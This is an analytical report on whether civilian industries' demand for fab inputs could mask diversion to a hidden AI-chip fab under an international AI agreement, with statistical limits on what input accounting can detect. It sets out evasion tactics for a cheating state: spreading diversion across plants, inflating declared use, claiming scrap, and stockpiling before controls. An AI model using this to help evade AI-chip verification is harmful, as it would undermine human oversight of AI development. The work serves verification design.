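# Displays, Solar Cells, Mature Chips and MEMS as Cover for Diverted Chip-Fab Inputs

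## What a chip fab buys, and who else buys it

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, which are thin polished discs of crystal. A fab's inputs are everything it buys to run, including wafers, gases, liquid chemicals, machines and the parts that wear out inside them. Few of these inputs are used only to make chips. Makers of display panels, solar cells, older kinds of chips and microscopic sensors also buy many of them.

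This shared demand matters for proposed international agreements to cap or halt the production of AI chips. A state that joined such an agreement and meant to cheat could run an undeclared fab, which is either a whole fab or a production line inside a declared one that it hides from the other parties. It could supply that fab by diversion, which means moving inputs away from their declared uses. Background demand is the quantity of an input that declared civilian industries use in a year. Cover is the largest diversion that this demand can hide from a given method of checking. It is large for some inputs and close to nothing for others, depending on what each step of chipmaking consumes and who else performs that step.

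### From bare wafer to packaged chip

A wafer supplier melts very pure silicon, pulls a single crystal out of the melt, saws it into discs called wafers and polishes them. Fabs that make modern processors buy wafers 300 mm across. They build the chips up in layers, repeating deposition, lithography, etching and cleaning for most layers. Leading-edge logic (processor chips of the 7 nm class and finer, including AI accelerators) can take a thousand or more operations over about three months. The nanometre figures name manufacturing generations and no longer measure any particular part of the chip.

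Deposition lays down the thin films. In the most common method, gases flow into a heated or plasma-filled chamber and react to leave a solid on the wafer. Silane, a compound of silicon and hydrogen, leaves silicon, or silicon nitride if the fab adds ammonia. Tungsten hexafluoride leaves tungsten. Other machines knock metal atoms off a solid target onto the wafer, or plate it with copper from a bath. Film also builds up on the chamber walls. Fabs strip it off with nitrogen trifluoride, and this cleaning accounts for a good deal of their spending on gas.

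In lithography, the fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. A scanner projects a pattern onto it through a mask, and a liquid developer washes part of the film away. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. An immersion scanner uses 193 nm light through a film of water, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. A fab can reach the 7 nm class with immersion scanners alone if it splits one layer's pattern over several exposures, but this requires more etching and produces more scrap. The inputs for lithography are the scanner, photoresist, developer, masks and the gas mixtures inside the scanner's laser.

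Etching removes film wherever the resist has left it bare. Most etching uses a plasma of gases containing fluorine, chlorine or bromine, but some is done in baths, where hydrofluoric acid dissolves silicon oxide. Doping then changes how parts of the silicon conduct. An ion implanter makes charged atoms from gases such as phosphine, arsine or boron trifluoride and fires them into the wafer. A short burst of heat then repairs the crystal.

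Between these steps the fab repeatedly cleans the wafer with sulphuric acid, hydrogen peroxide, ammonia, dilute hydrofluoric acid and large amounts of ultrapure water. It also polishes the wafer flat on a rotating pad fed with a slurry of fine abrasive particles. Finally, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into separate chips (dies), tests them and mounts them on a base that carries the wiring. An AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor.

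Nearly every material on this list comes in more than one grade, the purity class in which a supplier sells a chemical, gas or silicon feedstock. People in the trade often count purity in nines. Five nines means 99.999 per cent pure, or ten parts per million of impurity. Nine nines means one part per billion, ten thousand times less. Grade complicates any estimate of cover, because a large civilian market in a lower grade helps a cheating state only if that state can purify what it diverts. It would then have to buy and hide a purification plant as well.

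### Four industries that share the steps

A flat display panel is a sheet of glass with a transistor behind every pixel. Panel makers deposit silicon and silicon nitride from silane and ammonia, clean their chambers with nitrogen trifluoride, and print and etch patterns much as a chip fab does, though the patterns are far coarser. Their purchases overlap with a fab's in gases and wet chemicals. They don't need silicon wafers, and machines built for their glass sheets, which can measure three metres on a side, are of no use to a fab.

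Solar cells start from silicon wafers, but these are thinner than chip wafers, roughly square and of a lower grade. The manufacturer roughens the surface in a chemical bath, dopes it in a furnace, coats it with silicon nitride to reduce reflection, and screen-prints metal paste onto it to form contacts. Making an ordinary silicon cell therefore requires deposition, doping and wet etching, but not a lithography scanner or polishing slurry.

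Mature-node chips, or legacy chips, are those of the 28 nm class and coarser. They are used in car electronics, power supplies, display drivers and household appliances. Of the four industries, mature-node chipmaking is by far the closest to leading-edge logic, because it uses every step in the list, mostly on the same families of machines, and the chips with the finest features need immersion scanners.

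MEMS (micro-electromechanical systems) are tiny sensors and moving parts made with chip-making methods, such as a phone's accelerometer and microphone or a tyre-pressure gauge. Makers deposit, print, dope and etch on silicon, usually on wafers smaller than 300 mm and with coarse lithography. The industry differs from others in etching very deep into the silicon and bonding whole wafers to each other.

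Regulators already group the four together. In eCFR's *Electronics Manufacturing* (2010), the online text of a US rule on reporting greenhouse gases, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put chips, MEMS, liquid-crystal displays and solar cells into a single category, defined by the use of fluorinated gases or nitrous oxide in production. ISO's *Stationary source emissions* (2024), an international standard, gives one method of calculating emissions for all four. The table of affected firms in EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Final Amendments and Confidentiality Determinations for Electronics* (2013) lists chips and solar cells under one industry code, and liquid-crystal displays and MEMS under another. Official statistics collected at that level cannot separate a chip fab's purchases from a solar factory's, so they are hard to use for measuring background demand.

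SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, sells a market report on 71 specialty gases bought by makers of chips, compound semiconductors (devices on materials such as gallium nitride), flat panels and solar cells. The list includes silane, ammonia, phosphine and nitrogen trifluoride, which all have large uses outside chips. It also includes boron trifluoride and germanium tetrafluoride enriched in a single isotope, which suppliers make for the ion implanters in chip fabs. The public summary does not give volumes or show which industries buy which gases. The paid edition forecasts volumes for seven regional markets, including China, so a verifier could at least buy a commercial estimate of background demand.

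The table below sorts the main inputs by what each industry's process requires. It shows only whether an industry buys an input, and "some" means that anything from a niche to a sizeable minority of its producers do.

| Input | Step | Displays | Solar cells | Mature-node chips | MEMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm polished wafers | Wafer | No | No | Yes | Some |
| Purified silicon feedstock | Wafer | No | Yes, lower grade | Yes, through wafer suppliers | Yes, through wafer suppliers |
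| Silane, ammonia | Deposition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nitrogen trifluoride | Chamber cleaning | Yes | Some | Yes | Some |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | Deposition | No | No | Yes | Some |
| Photoresist and developer | Lithography | Yes, coarser types | No | Yes | Yes |
| Immersion scanners | Lithography | No | No | Yes, for the finest layers | No |
| EUV scanners | Lithography | No | No | No | No |
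| Fluorinated etching gases | Etching | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Hydrofluoric acid | Etching, cleaning | Yes | Yes, lower grade | Yes | Yes |
| Phosphorus and boron compounds | Doping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Polishing slurry | Polishing | Some | No | Yes | Some |
| Wafer bonders | Packaging | No | No | Some | Yes |

In the table, bulk gases and acids have buyers in nearly every industry, while scanners have buyers in one industry or none. Specificity is how strongly the purchase of an input indicates leading-edge logic and no other product. It is high for an EUV scanner and almost zero for a cylinder of ammonia.

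### Why an agreement would have to look for fabs

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement begin with finished chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips through their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and a covert data centre may be hard to spot. The plan is to locate chips at a starting point, such as the fab that made them, and monitor them from then on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats it as a separate task to show that no actor has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

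This kind of chain of custody covers only the chips that enter it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid any concentration of chips above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 accelerator. A 300 mm wafer has room for about sixty dies of the H100's size, so one wafer from an unmonitored fab holds enough dies for more than three times the limit, before losses to defects and before anyone adds memory.

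In a later post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, the writer guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and expects the number to fall as chips burn out. That forecast depends on the writer's expectation that monitoring would catch effectively all new production, because a hidden fab would add chips to the unmonitored stock every month.

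The proposals for monitoring production itself mostly involve inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit fabs, estimate maximum output from floor area or the number of lithography machines, and take sample chips midway through production. MIRI suggests cameras and spot checks that count components at each stage and confirm that the fab has disposed of defective parts. The notes to a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence, recommend monitoring HBM production, logic die fabrication, packaging and later assembly, as well as EUV machines, a key input.

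All of this works best at declared sites. Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an earlier inspection system built around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon in spite of it. The stronger system that followed has no known major failure. Baker lists procurement monitoring, which means watching what a state buys, among the methods that reach beyond declared sites. Wasil and colleagues apply the idea to AI, with customs officers looking for unexplained movements of hardware, equipment or raw materials, and banks flagging unusual purchases. They also note that a state could avoid customs data by making the chips domestically.

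*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because such fabs are too large and complex to build in secret, and it expects this to remain true for some years. It adds that tracking chip-making equipment would help if smaller fabs ever became worth hiding. The argument against covert fabs seems right for a state starting from nothing. It is less convincing for a state with a large declared chip industry, which already has trained staff, suppliers and possibly spare floor space. MIRI concedes that China's emerging domestic supply chain produces some notable AI chips.

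Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals policy by policy. Six include tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections, and two include export controls on fab equipment. Their comparison has no row for wafers, gases or chemicals, although some of the proposals mention them. Scher and colleagues, for example, list export controls on "chip manufacturing inputs". *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey from April 2026, covers tampering with a chip's design or fabrication, which is a different problem from diversion. No published study appears to measure, input by input, how much diversion the other industries could hide, though intelligence agencies may well have done so in private. The estimates of cover in the following sections are therefore original calculations from industry data, and nobody has reviewed them.

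### A hidden fab, a hidden line, and switched capacity

Input data can reveal a lot about some violations and next to nothing about others.

Everything that a hidden fab on its own site consumes must be diverted from the declared economy or never enter it. In principle, an accountant could add up national production and imports of an input, subtract exports, changes in stock and declared use, and look at what remains. In practice, the remainder is never zero, because firms misreport, spill and stockpile. If a hidden fab starts work on 5,000 wafers a month in a country whose declared fabs start a million, and uses inputs at the same rate per wafer, it adds half a per cent to their consumption. The share is even smaller for gases that display and solar makers also buy. Machines are easier to track because an accountant can list them one by one.

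A hidden line inside a declared fab is harder to detect in national trade data, because the fab has a legitimate reason to receive the deliveries. It is easier to detect in the site's own accounts. If the fab declares 50,000 wafer starts a month and the hidden line adds 5,000, the site consumes about 10 per cent more inputs than its declared output requires. An inspector who knew the normal use per wafer might notice the excess, but normal use depends on the product, so a legitimate change in product mix could also explain it. The same problem makes it hard to monitor advanced and mature fabs built next to each other, as in the disputed Chinese cases.

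The last possibility is that a fab switches declared capacity to forbidden chips, in which case its purchases may all be legitimate. A fab that makes phone processors can make AI processors with the same wafers, gases and scanners, so its recorded use of inputs would barely change. Upgrading a mature-node fab to the 7 nm class would be easier to detect, because each wafer would need more exposures and more etching. Even under a total ban on new AI chips, somebody would still have to check that working fabs made only other chips, according to the notes at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies.

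A customer has already deceived a fab in a similar way. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Chinese firm Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that dominates advanced chipmaking. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that fabs had considerable difficulty detecting customers who misdescribed their designs. Accounting for gases or wafers would not have helped TSMC, because the evidence was in the design and later in the finished product, where an AI chip can be recognized by its large HBM capacity and its circuitry for multiplying matrices.

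## How much diversion a given demand can hide

Whether civilian demand can hide a diversion depends on how much the undeclared fab needs and how large the errors are in everyone else's accounts. The fab's needs scale with its wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins processing each month. The yardstick for every input is the reference fab, a hypothetical undeclared fab that starts 5,000 wafers a month.

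### The reference fab

The figure of 5,000 comes from working backwards from a stock of AI chips large enough to matter, taken here as 500,000 H100-equivalents. The H100's die measures 814 mm², and a 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², equal to about 87 dies. A standard approximation subtracts π × 300 / √(2 × 814), or about 23, for the incomplete dies around the rim, which leaves about 63 candidates. If 60 per cent of them work (the yield), a wafer gives about 38 good dies, and 500,000 dies take about 13,000 wafers. The reference fab would start that many in less than three months.

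This assumes a process as good as the one TSMC used for the H100. A state without EUV machines would probably be limited to the 7 nm class, where the obvious example is Huawei's Ascend 910C. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100. Each 910C also contains two large dies where the H100 has one, so a good die is worth only 0.3 of an H100. The dies are a little smaller than the H100's, at roughly 665 mm², and about 80 fit on a wafer.

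| Chip | Yield | H100-equivalents per wafer | Wafers for 500,000 | Months at 5,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 class | 60% | 38 | 13,000 | 3 |
| Ascend 910C class | 60% | 14 | 35,000 | 7 |
| Ascend 910C class | 30% | 7 | 69,000 | 14 |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for China. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes 7 nm yields at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, as poor. It attributes this to an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making such large dies. None of the rows allows for packaging losses, which would raise the wafer counts further.

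A year of the reference fab's production, 60,000 wafers, comes to between 430,000 and 860,000 H100-equivalents of 7 nm chips. A fab a tenth of the size would need six to twelve years to reach half a million, and the chips would be obsolete by then. A fab ten times the size would have rivalled all of SMIC's advanced production in 2025. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They consider these estimates conservative. The reference fab's 5,000 wafers a month is a twelfth of the 2026 figure. The growth they expect between 2026 and 2027 would equal four reference fabs, not counting the fabs Huawei is building for itself.

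They write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would yield millions of Ascend dies per month, but the die figure needs correcting before anyone uses it to size a fab. At 80 candidate dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million dies before any losses to defects. They probably meant millions per year, which fits their other estimate that all of SMIC's advanced capacity together could make tens of millions of dies a year.

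The yardstick counts only logic wafers, but an AI accelerator is not much use without high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million memory stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or eight each. The reference fab's yearly output of 7 nm chips would need between 6 and 12 million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to make about 2 million in 2026. A state running the reference fab would need a large stockpile of memory or a second hidden operation to make it, which would consume more wafers, gases and chemicals. The calculations below therefore understate what a complete programme would have to divert.

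Other people have also imagined or measured hidden computing on a scale of about half a million H100-equivalents. *AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends, rather than forecasts, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal would divert chips amounting to 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. One branch of the scenario follows a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, in a world that has some 200 million at the start of 2029.

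Those chips come out of existing stock, and the diversion stops when the deal begins. The reference fab would add a comparable number every year. How much that matters depends on the agreement. In AI 2040, the legal stock keeps growing, and the half-million hidden chips are 0.25% of it. AI 2040 predicts that a project that small would advance very slowly. Under an agreement that shut down chip production, the same fab would be adding to the only growing stock in the world.

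The amount is large by present-day standards. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. A state could also find places to put this many chips. Scher and colleagues think data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, but Scher and Thiergart believe a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips and train models across many of them. Half a million H100s would fill 100 such clusters.

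Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall, so a smaller fab could eventually supply a violation. The results below scale in proportion to fab size, so detecting a fab that makes 500 wafers a month requires accounts ten times as accurate as detecting one that makes 5,000.

### The smallest detectable diversion

If inspectors keep a national account of one input, they can calculate the remainder left after trade, changes in stock and the expected use by declared industries. Even if nothing has been diverted, the remainder will be somewhat above or below zero, because meters drift and nobody knows exactly how much each factory should have used.

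Let B be background demand and u be the relative error of the account, meaning the standard deviation of the remainder divided by B. If B is 1,000 tonnes a year and u is 2 per cent, an honest country's remainder will usually fall within 20 tonnes of zero, and within 40 tonnes about 95 per cent of the time. This assumes that the errors are normally distributed around zero.

The inspectors must choose a threshold for the remainder, above which they raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cheats but also accuses more honest states. If the inspectors accept false alarms in 5 per cent of checks, they set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations above zero, because 5 per cent of the area under a bell curve lies beyond that point. If z_a is this multiple, the threshold is z_a × u × B.

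Diversion shifts the whole curve upwards by D, the amount diverted. If D exactly equals the alarm level, the remainder is as likely to fall below it as above, and the inspectors catch the cheat half the time. To catch it 95 per cent of the time, D has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard deviations. Call this second multiple z_b. The smallest detectable diversion is therefore

D = (z_a + z_b) × u × B

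and with 5 per cent false alarms and 95 per cent detection the multiplier is 3.29. In the example of 1,000 tonnes and 2 per cent, inspectors could reliably catch a diversion of about 66 tonnes. B and D can cover a month or a year, as long as both cover the same period.

The multiplier is a policy choice. Inspectors might tolerate only one false alarm in a hundred checks, because a false accusation could wreck an agreement, and they would then need a multiplier of 3.97. If they instead accepted a 50 per cent chance of detection, believing that was enough to deter diversion, they would need only 1.645.

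A government that knows the inspectors' alarm level and wants at least a 90 per cent chance of passing a single check can divert at most 0.36 × u × B, about a ninth of the smallest diversion the inspectors can reliably catch. Between those two amounts, neither side can be confident of the result. For an agreement that relies on deterrence, the effective limit on a cautious cheat is therefore well below the smallest detectable diversion, though a reckless or desperate government might accept a greater risk of being caught.

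The error u is hard to estimate. No public figure for it appears to exist for any chipmaking input, and even AI chips are only partly accounted for in public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China in general and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. The upper end of its range for smuggling is more than five times the lower end. AI chips should be among the easier goods to account for, because they are expensive and a few firms make nearly all of them. But Epoch works from public sources, whereas treaty inspectors would see company books and could visit the sites. The examples below use errors of 1, 2 and 5 per cent, though 1 per cent seems optimistic for a national account.

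Dividing D by the amount of the input that the hidden fab uses per wafer gives the result in wafers. Suppose declared industry uses 10,000 tonnes a year of an invented gas, with an error of 5 per cent in the account. The smallest detectable diversion is then 1,645 tonnes. At half a kilogram per wafer, that is enough for 3.3 million wafers a year. The reference fab needs only 30 tonnes, which would be too little to detect. Each real gas needs its own calculation, because use per wafer varies a great deal and because some gases, like nitrogen trifluoride, have big buyers outside chipmaking.

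### A worked case: 300 mm wafers

Wafers need hardly any conversion, since each wafer start uses one, ignoring the test wafers that fabs also buy. Background demand for wafers is enormous, although they look like a promising input to watch because display makers and solar factories don't buy them.

SEMI expects world 300 mm capacity to grow by 7 per cent a year to 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028, according to SemiMedia's *Global 300mm fab capacity to hit record by 2028* (2025). That growth rate implies about 9.7 million for 2026, close to the 9.6 million that SEMI (2023) had forecast. Capacity at 7 nm and below is a small part of this. It was 850,000 wafers a month in 2024, and SEMI expected it to pass 1 million in 2026.

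In the same 2023 forecast, SEMI expected China to have capacity for 2.4 million wafers a month in 2026, a quarter of the world total. This figure is less reliable because China has been building quickly since then. The true number may be higher, which would make its cover larger. These figures also measure capacity, and fabs rarely run full. An inspector who inferred wafer use from capacity would have to guess how busy the fabs were, and guessing 85 per cent when the truth was 80 would overstate wafer use by about 6 per cent.

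The table applies the formula to each of these backgrounds, treating capacity as actual use. The middle columns give the smallest detectable diversion in wafers a month. The last column gives the largest error at which inspectors could still catch the reference fab.

| Background (wafers a month) | 1% error | 2% error | 5% error | Error needed to catch 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, all 300 mm (9.7 million) | 319,000 | 638,000 | 1,600,000 | 0.016% |
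| World, 7 nm and below (1 million) | 33,000 | 66,000 | 165,000 | 0.15% |
| China, all 300 mm (2.4 million) | 79,000 | 158,000 | 395,000 | 0.06% |
| SMIC, 7 nm and below (60,000) | 2,000 | 3,900 | 9,900 | 2.5% |

With an error of 2 per cent, China's ordinary demand for 300 mm wafers could hide more than thirty reference fabs, which is over two and a half times SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026. A cheat who wanted a 90 per cent chance of going undetected could still divert about 17,000 wafers a month, enough for three reference fabs. Detecting one reference fab would require a national account accurate to about one part in 1,600, and trade and production statistics seem unlikely ever to be that accurate.

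The bottom row is for a hypothetical input that only SMIC's advanced lines buy. An account accurate to 2 per cent would be enough to detect the reference fab there, because the background is smaller while the fab is the same as in the other rows. Inspectors can either look for an input with few other buyers or divide the background into smaller pieces.

### National totals and plant accounts

Dividing up the background demand means keeping a separate account for every plant. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. According to Baker, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors regularly verify the accounts of the declared facilities.

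Suppose a country has 100 fabs that each start 20,000 wafers a month, or 2 million in all, and each plant's account has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, or 400 wafers. If the state diverts wafers from only one plant, the smallest detectable diversion is 3.29 × 400, or about 1,300 wafers a month. The reference fab would need almost four times as much, so the inspectors would very probably detect the diversion.

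If the state spreads the diversion evenly over all 100 plants, the inspectors have to look at the sum. Some plants will have overstated their use by chance and others will have understated it, so the errors partly cancel. The standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of plants, to 400 × √100, or 4,000 wafers, and the smallest detectable diversion is about 13,000 wafers, ten times the figure for a single plant. If the inspectors instead relied on one national account with a 2 per cent error, they would miss anything below about 132,000 wafers, which is ten times higher again.

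The figure for a single plant is slightly optimistic, because inspectors don't know in advance which plant to suspect. If they test all 100 at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent each, they will accuse an average of five innocent plants per round. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the country to 5 per cent, they need a much stricter threshold at each plant, about 3.28 standard deviations, which raises the smallest detectable diversion from one plant to about 2,000 wafers a month.

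So the state has a strong reason to spread its diversion across plants. If it took the reference fab's 5,000 wafers from ten plants, each would lose 500, and the chance that any of the ten set off its alarm would be about one in five. A test on the sum of all 100 accounts would catch the diversion about a third of the time. But each additional plant needs somebody to falsify its books and somebody to drive the wafers away, which makes the scheme harder to keep secret. A whistleblower at one plant could expose a diversion that the accounts had not revealed.

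The cancellation works only for independent errors, and this assumption is probably the weakest in the calculation. Suppose that inspectors estimate normal scrap with a rule of thumb, and the rule is 1 per cent too generous at every plant. The mistakes then all point the same way and add up in full. In the example, 1 per cent of 2 million is 20,000 wafers, five times the standard deviation from all the independent errors together. If c is the shared relative error and N the number of equal plants, the relative error of the total is

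√(u²/N + c²)

Having more plants shrinks the contribution of the independent error, u, towards zero but does not reduce the shared error, c. With 100 plants and u at 2 per cent, increasing c from zero to 1 per cent raises the smallest detectable diversion spread over the whole country from 13,000 wafers a month to 67,000. With 10,000 plants it would still be 66,000. For 100 plants, a shared error of 0.2 per cent contributes as much as all the independent errors combined.

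Comparing plants with one another partly avoids this problem. If the scrap rule is wrong everywhere, a plant that has lost 5,000 wafers will still stand out from the other 99, because the error affects them all alike. But this comparison would miss a diversion spread evenly over every plant. It also works best between plants that make similar products, and a country may have few of those.

Plant accounts can reveal only wafers that go missing after reaching a declared fab. If a wafer supplier sends an unrecorded crate straight to the hidden fab, the accounts of the 100 declared fabs still balance, and better statistics cannot reveal the diversion. The inspectors would also need accounts for the wafer suppliers, going back to the silicon they melt, and for the producers of gases and chemicals.

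### What time adds

A fab that runs on diverted inputs for years becomes easier to detect over time. The total diverted grows in proportion to the number of months, while the error in the running total grows only with the square root of that number if monthly errors are independent. The smallest detectable rate of diversion is therefore half as large after four months as after one, and a quarter as large after sixteen.

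Collecting data over more months helps a lot when the account is already nearly good enough. For the 100 plants with independent errors, seven months of data would lower the limit on a diversion spread across them from 13,000 wafers a month to 5,000. In those seven months the reference fab would have started 35,000 wafers, enough for between 250,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents on a 7 nm process. Each wafer spends about three months in the fab, so the finished chips would come later, giving the inspectors some extra time.

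Longer monitoring does not make up for an inaccurate account. With a monthly error of 2 per cent in a background of 2.4 million wafers, detecting the reference fab from a national total would take about 1,000 months, or more than eighty years. That assumes the errors are independent from month to month, but a meter that reads 1 per cent high in January probably reads 1 per cent high in June. Like errors shared between plants, such errors do not average out, however often the check is repeated.

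The inspectors must also base their decision on the running total rather than on each month separately, because twelve monthly tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would give an honest country a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in the year.

The background is also growing. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* projects that total installed chip capacity will rise by 5 per cent in 2026 and 6 per cent in 2027, with China keeping the largest share. If China's 300 mm capacity grew by 5 per cent from 2.4 million wafers a month, the increase would be 120,000 wafers a month, or 24 reference fabs. An inspector who misjudged the growth rate by one percentage point would be wrong by almost five reference fabs. If u stays the same, the smallest detectable diversion grows as fast as the industry, and at 7 per cent a year it doubles in about ten years.

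Purchases stockpiled before an agreement takes effect don't appear in the later accounts. This kind of stockpiling is well established. For example, Patel and colleagues report that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China in the month between the announcement of US controls and their enforcement.

### Several inputs at once

The reference fab buys many inputs, and the inspectors can keep an account for each. For each input, the signal-to-noise ratio, s, is the amount the reference fab needs divided by the standard deviation of the account, u × B. If s is 3.29 or more for an input, that input's account alone is enough to detect the fab at the standard used above.

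If the errors for different inputs are independent, the ratios combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

S = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

This is the best that inspectors can do if they weight each account by how much it reveals. Because the ratios are squared, small ones add very little. For 300 mm wafers in China with a 2 per cent error, s is 5,000 / 48,000, or about 0.1. Two such accounts give 0.15, and inspectors would need about 1,000 to reach 3.29. SEMI's market report on specialty gases covers 71 gases. If each were as revealing as wafers, S would be 0.88, and inspectors would catch the reference fab about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if they raised alarms at random.

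Suppose an input is required only by SMIC's advanced lines, which run 60,000 wafers a month, and the error is again 2 per cent, or 1,200 wafers. The ratio is then 5,000 / 1,200, or about 4.2, slightly more than detection requires. Adding all 71 gases would raise the total only to 4.3, so an agency with a limited budget would do better to improve its account of this one input than to open 71 new ones. This is the statistical reason to examine how specific each input is, and it is strongest for an input with almost no other buyers. The calculation is different for machines such as scanners, because inspectors can count them one by one and a percentage error means little.

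Relying on a single specific input has a practical weakness. A state that knows which account would expose it will focus on that one, by making the input domestically, smuggling it or redesigning the process to avoid it. Only the many weak accounts would then remain. They may be more useful for forcing the state to falsify many records than for the statistical evidence they provide.

Correlated errors make matters worse for the common inputs. Inspectors work out the expected use of nearly everything from the same figure, the number of wafers that declared fabs say they started. If that figure is 1 per cent off, then the expected use of silane, hydrofluoric acid and photoresist is off by about 1 per cent too, and the remainders all move together. For n inputs with the same ratio s and a correlation ρ between their errors, the combined ratio is

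S = s × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

As n grows, this approaches a limit of s / √ρ. With a correlation of 0.25, the limit is twice the value for a single input. The 71 gases would give about 0.2, compared with 0.88 if their errors were independent.

Correlation between two accounts can also help, just as comparing plants does. If the same miscount of wafers distorts both accounts equally, subtracting one from the other removes the error. The hidden fab is then detectable only if it uses the two inputs in different proportions from declared industry. A 7 nm line without EUV does, because it etches and exposes each wafer more often than a mature-node fab. But its effect on the national ratio is still small unless declared industry uses little of one of the inputs.

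### Inflated declarations

The analysis so far treats errors as accidental, but a state that cheats will introduce some deliberately. The simplest method is to declare civilian use that never happened. If the hidden fab takes 5,000 wafers a month and the declared fabs overstate their wafer starts by 5,000, the remainder returns to zero. The false claim also raises the expected use of gases and chemicals, so it can hide the diversion of every input, to the extent that the hidden fab uses them in the same proportions as the declared fabs claim to. More accurate meters or a longer run of data would not help.

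Overstating demand by 5,000 wafers a month would inflate a total of 2.4 million by only 0.2 per cent. Spread over the 100 plants of the earlier example, that is 50 wafers each. A single plant would have to inflate its own figure by 25 per cent and then show where the extra wafers went. It could claim to have sold chips that no customer received, but it would be easier to claim that it scrapped the wafers. Low yields are embarrassing but common, and a fab starting up a new product can lose a large share of its production for honest reasons.

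Only evidence independent of the declarer can expose a false declaration. Inspectors could count wafers as they enter and leave a line, weigh the scrap, or compare declared sales with what customers abroad say they bought. Baker's account of nuclear verification includes on-site measurement, checks on facility layout and continuous surveillance, as well as accounting records. For chip fabs, inspectors would have to apply the same measures at enough plants, often enough, that a state could not attribute its phantom wafers to unmonitored ones.

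## Display panels and nitrogen trifluoride

Nitrogen trifluoride (NF3), a gas used to clean deposition chambers, should offer even more cover than 300 mm wafers, because both display-panel makers and chip fabs buy it. Some of the gas escapes into the air, where scientists can measure it without relying on anyone's records.

### How the gas cleans a chamber

Flakes of film from the walls of a deposition chamber would ruin later wafers, so the fab has to clean the walls regularly, preferably without opening the chamber. It feeds NF3 through a plasma, a gas so energetic that molecules in it break apart, and the plasma splits off fluorine atoms. These turn the solid silicon on the walls into silicon tetrafluoride, a gas that the pumps carry away:

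4 NF3 + 3 Si → 3 SiF4 + 2 N2

The equation gives the minimum amount of gas needed. A silicon film one micrometre thick weighs 2.3 grams per square metre, and removing it takes at least 7.9 grams of NF3. A film the size of a 300 mm wafer takes about half a gram. A sheet of display glass three metres on a side has the area of 127 wafers, and the same film on it would take about 70 grams. Real cleaning needs more, because the chamber walls have a different area from the glass or wafer and some of the gas passes through without reacting.

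Panel makers coat the whole sheet with silicon and silicon nitride, even though the transistors occupy only a small part of it. This is why an industry with coarse circuits and few layers can use so much nitrogen trifluoride.

In a SEMI article with data for 2018, analysts at Linx Consulting ranked displays as the second-largest user of specialty gases after chips, though panel makers buy a much narrower range. Korea and China set out early to develop display industries and built up large supplies of NF3 and silicon gases to serve them, which explains a good deal of China's capacity to make NF3.

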